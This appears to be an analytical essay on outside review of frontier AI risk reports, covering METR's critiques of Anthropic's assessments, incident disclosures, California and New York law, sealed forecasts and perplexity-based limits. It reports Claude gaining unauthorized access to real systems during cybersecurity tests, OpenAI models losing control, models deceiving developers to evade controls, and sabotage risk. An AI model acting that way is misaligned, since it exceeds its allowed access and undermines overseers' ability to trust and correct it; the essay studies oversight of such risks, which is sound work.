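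The first condition has become unclear. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold as a company, a day after judging that its newest model did not meet it on its own. A strict reader could conclude that Anthropic still has no highly capable model and therefore does not need an outside review. Anthropic's next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, should show how the company interprets the rule.

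By mid-August the trust hadn't used its power to request a review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz thought it should request one next time. METR has reviewed several of the company's risk assessments under separate agreements.

### Where METR disagreed

Anthropic did a trial run of the process when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" and released two reviews with the report, one by others at Anthropic and one by METR.

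In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed both the 11 February version and Anthropic's revised draft of 3 March, and found weak reasoning in several places even in the later draft. Its main disagreement was about how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect a misaligned model.

When a model passes, the estimated chance that it is misaligned depends heavily on the tests' sensitivity, the share of misaligned models they catch. If 5% of models are misaligned and the tests catch 90% of those, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.5%. If the tests catch only half, a pass lowers it to about 2.6%. A company and a reviewer who disagree about sensitivity can therefore see the same pass and reach estimates that differ by a factor of about five.

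METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, contains the most detailed disagreement. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 1%.

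Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic questioned those five again and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never said that. Anthropic thought this person was "clearly answering something different", but METR considered it inaccurate to count a missing answer as a no. Questioning only the people who gave alarming answers has the same flaw as repeating only the alarming tests. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

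METR expected Anthropic to correct the count. It also recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and letting staff answer with any percentage. None of this changed the estimate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence. This included its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any field of research.

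One of METR's objections, that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, looks better with hindsight. For instance, AI could run every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic's February argument had ruled out only full automation. In November, the company announced that it had met its research threshold, citing acceleration.

METR's review of the August report may have had more effect. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the research threshold. According to Brinsa, it also suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the speedup than "less than two". Five days after the review was published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. But Anthropic had begun to strengthen the warnings in its prospectus before the review came out, and it had been giving METR data for some time. Outsiders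 can't tell whether METR changed Anthropic's mind or both were reacting to the same evidence.

### Access, speed and independence

A reviewer with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's reasoning or the company's records, and white-box access lets the reviewer study the model's inner workings. Proposals for graded access would match the level of access to the danger, because more access makes problems easier to find but also makes a leak more damaging to the company.

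METR has worked under different terms within a single year. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| METR's work | What METR used | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR: internal use at four companies | Information from the companies, under pilot agreements | No right to approve the industry-wide report |
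| METR: Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests of its own | Anthropic could review and edit it |
| Jurkovic and colleagues: misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| METR: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact it, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

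The reviewers with the deepest access were the least able to explain their conclusions publicly. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Deep access probably improves the reviewer's forecast, and perhaps the company's, more than the public's.

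In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check because ordinary readers can't judge the removal of text they haven't seen. In the contents list of Anthropic's first risk report, for example, one appendix is identified only by a note that the company redacted it.

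Thorough reviews are slow. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR published its two reviews 97 and 113 days after that date. At a doubling time of four months, the length of the tasks that models can complete would have nearly doubled by the second review. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was ready when the model was released, but Anthropic could edit what METR wrote.

A company's veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism. METR wanted to limit companies to redacting sensitive details, and by November it had such terms with Anthropic. METR admits that its four-company pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

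### What companies found when they looked again

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. Mowshowitz points out that the company had noticed none of these cases until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

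Two weeks later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Much of that disclosure came from a rival. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain of them. This is probably the clearest case so far of disclosure changing a frontier AI company's risk forecast.

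The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR's reviewers, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious.

Companies could prompt such searches more often by telling each other about incidents early. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. If a failure happens once in 100,000 test runs and four companies each do 50,000 runs, any one company has a 39% chance of seeing it, but the chance that at least one of them sees it is 86%. Such an agreement doesn't help the public directly, and a company still has to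 decide that an incident is worth reporting.

The August report also contains a correction that no reviewer had asked for. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on platforms where roughly 50,000 contractors talked to and rated Anthropic's models. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the filters off, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it called the risk "very low" in February. It now says the risk at that time was "low".

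Anthropic used a model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded, sensibly, that the discovery made similar unknown problems more likely.

METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, it might easily have missed the gap, because a reviewer who checks the reasoning in a document can't see a platform that the document leaves out, though someone who works on the platform can. In April an outsider told Anthropic about a separate problem on the platform. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work.

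Anthropic also had Claude review part of the August report. It gave the reviewer, a copy of Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but still published the report.

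No outside reviewer has had Claude's combination of speed and access. But Anthropic trained Claude, and the section Claude reviewed concerned the danger that Anthropic's models might mislead people. The most useful thing in Claude's review may be the fact that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. Anthropic could have published this itself, and readers could not have learned it from the "low" rating alone.

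### What the law requires

Models that a company uses but doesn't release are the hardest for outsiders to forecast. Proposals to disclose internal deployment would have companies publish details such as when they began using a model, how it compares with public ones and how closely they monitor it. In August Anthropic disclosed some of this about "Model 2", which it doesn't plan to release. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's index of capabilities, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The gap was much bigger on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Someone who knew only about the 1.5-point lead would probably have underestimated how much Model 2 could speed up research.

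California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders normally can't read them or find out whether the summaries have changed anyone's estimate.

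The summaries give a regulator some warning about hidden models, but they can leave out the same uncertainty that public reports do. METR had to read Anthropic's private report to learn that the company found it plausible that its research was already going more than twice as fast. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This rule comes closest to addressing what happened at Exxon, but to enforce it, the state would need to know what a company privately believed.

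Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives them a reason to promise little. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that this document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, and replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

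Laws on incident reporting could improve forecasts by showing how often things go wrong. From 2027, California will publish a yearly report with anonymized information about serious incidents. The state's law, SB 53, counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, but it can also count cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Many of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the state would probably not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

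Europe's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a forecast that someone could score, because companies that follow it estimate when they will reach the next risk tier. They give these estimates to the European Commission's AI Office and need to publish at most a summary of the document that contains them. The AI Office doesn't seem to have published or scored any. With perhaps one estimate a year from each company, the AI Office would need many years to learn whether a particular company forecasts well. It could learn much sooner whether the companies as a group expect to reach risk tiers earlier or later than they do.

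### Sealed forecasts

A company can also keep a forecast secret and prove later that it made the forecast. It can do this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

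The company would seal a forecast in four steps:

1. It writes down the question, the probability, the closing date and the rule for deciding the outcome.
2. It adds a long random string to the file.
3. It computes the fingerprint and publishes it somewhere that records the date.
4. After the closing date it publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that it matches.

The random string prevents guessing. If the file contained only a standard sentence and a whole-number percentage, a rival who knew the sentence could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible files in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. With 40 random characters added, there are too many possible files for anyone to try.

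Sealing a forecast keeps it from rivals while it is still valuable to them, and stops the company from later changing what it says it expected. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that progress was "happening faster than we thought", a sealed forecast from the year before would have shown how much faster. Prat's model also suggests that people who want to look competent have less reason to say what their audience expects if the audience sees the forecast only after learning the outcome.

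A company could still cheat by sealing 12 forecasts, each naming a different month, and later opening only the correct one. To prevent this, it would have to publish a numbered list of its questions, allow only one forecast for each, and commit to opening them all. Any forecast it failed to open could get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. A reviewer such as METR could keep a copy of each sealed forecast and check that it contains the estimate executives used.

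Sealed forecasts don't warn anyone outside the company, because outsiders can't read them until it's too late to act. A company could solve that by showing the unsealed forecasts to a regulator in confidence. A court could also order the company to hand them over, so sealing doesn't remove the legal reason to avoid writing forecasts down. No frontier AI company seems to have published sealed forecasts of this kind. OpenAI came closest when it registered its predictions of GPT-4's coding scores before training finished, but outsiders had to take the company's word for the date.

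### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

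To calculate perplexity, split a text into N pieces and record the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each piece before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity would make a convenient limit because companies can forecast it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which OpenAI predicted accurately for GPT-4 long before training ended. A company could estimate well in advance when it would reach a limit, and outsiders could check how accurate the estimate was.

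But perplexity is a poor measure of danger. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This could make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. The company would stay within the limit, and could accurately forecast when it would reach it, even as its model became more dangerous.

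A company that wanted to look less advanced could also raise its model's perplexity by splitting text into bigger pieces. Suppose two models give the same text the same probability, but one splits it into 100 pieces with a probability of 1/16 each, while the other splits it into 200 pieces with a probability of 1/4 each. The first model's perplexity is 16 and the second's is 4. Companies could prevent this by measuring per character instead of per piece, but no such adjustment would fix the problem with reinforcement learning.

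Nobody has yet agreed to a limit, so the exchange hasn't changed any company's plans. But it led Anthropic to publish figures and objections within four days, before anyone relied on the measure.
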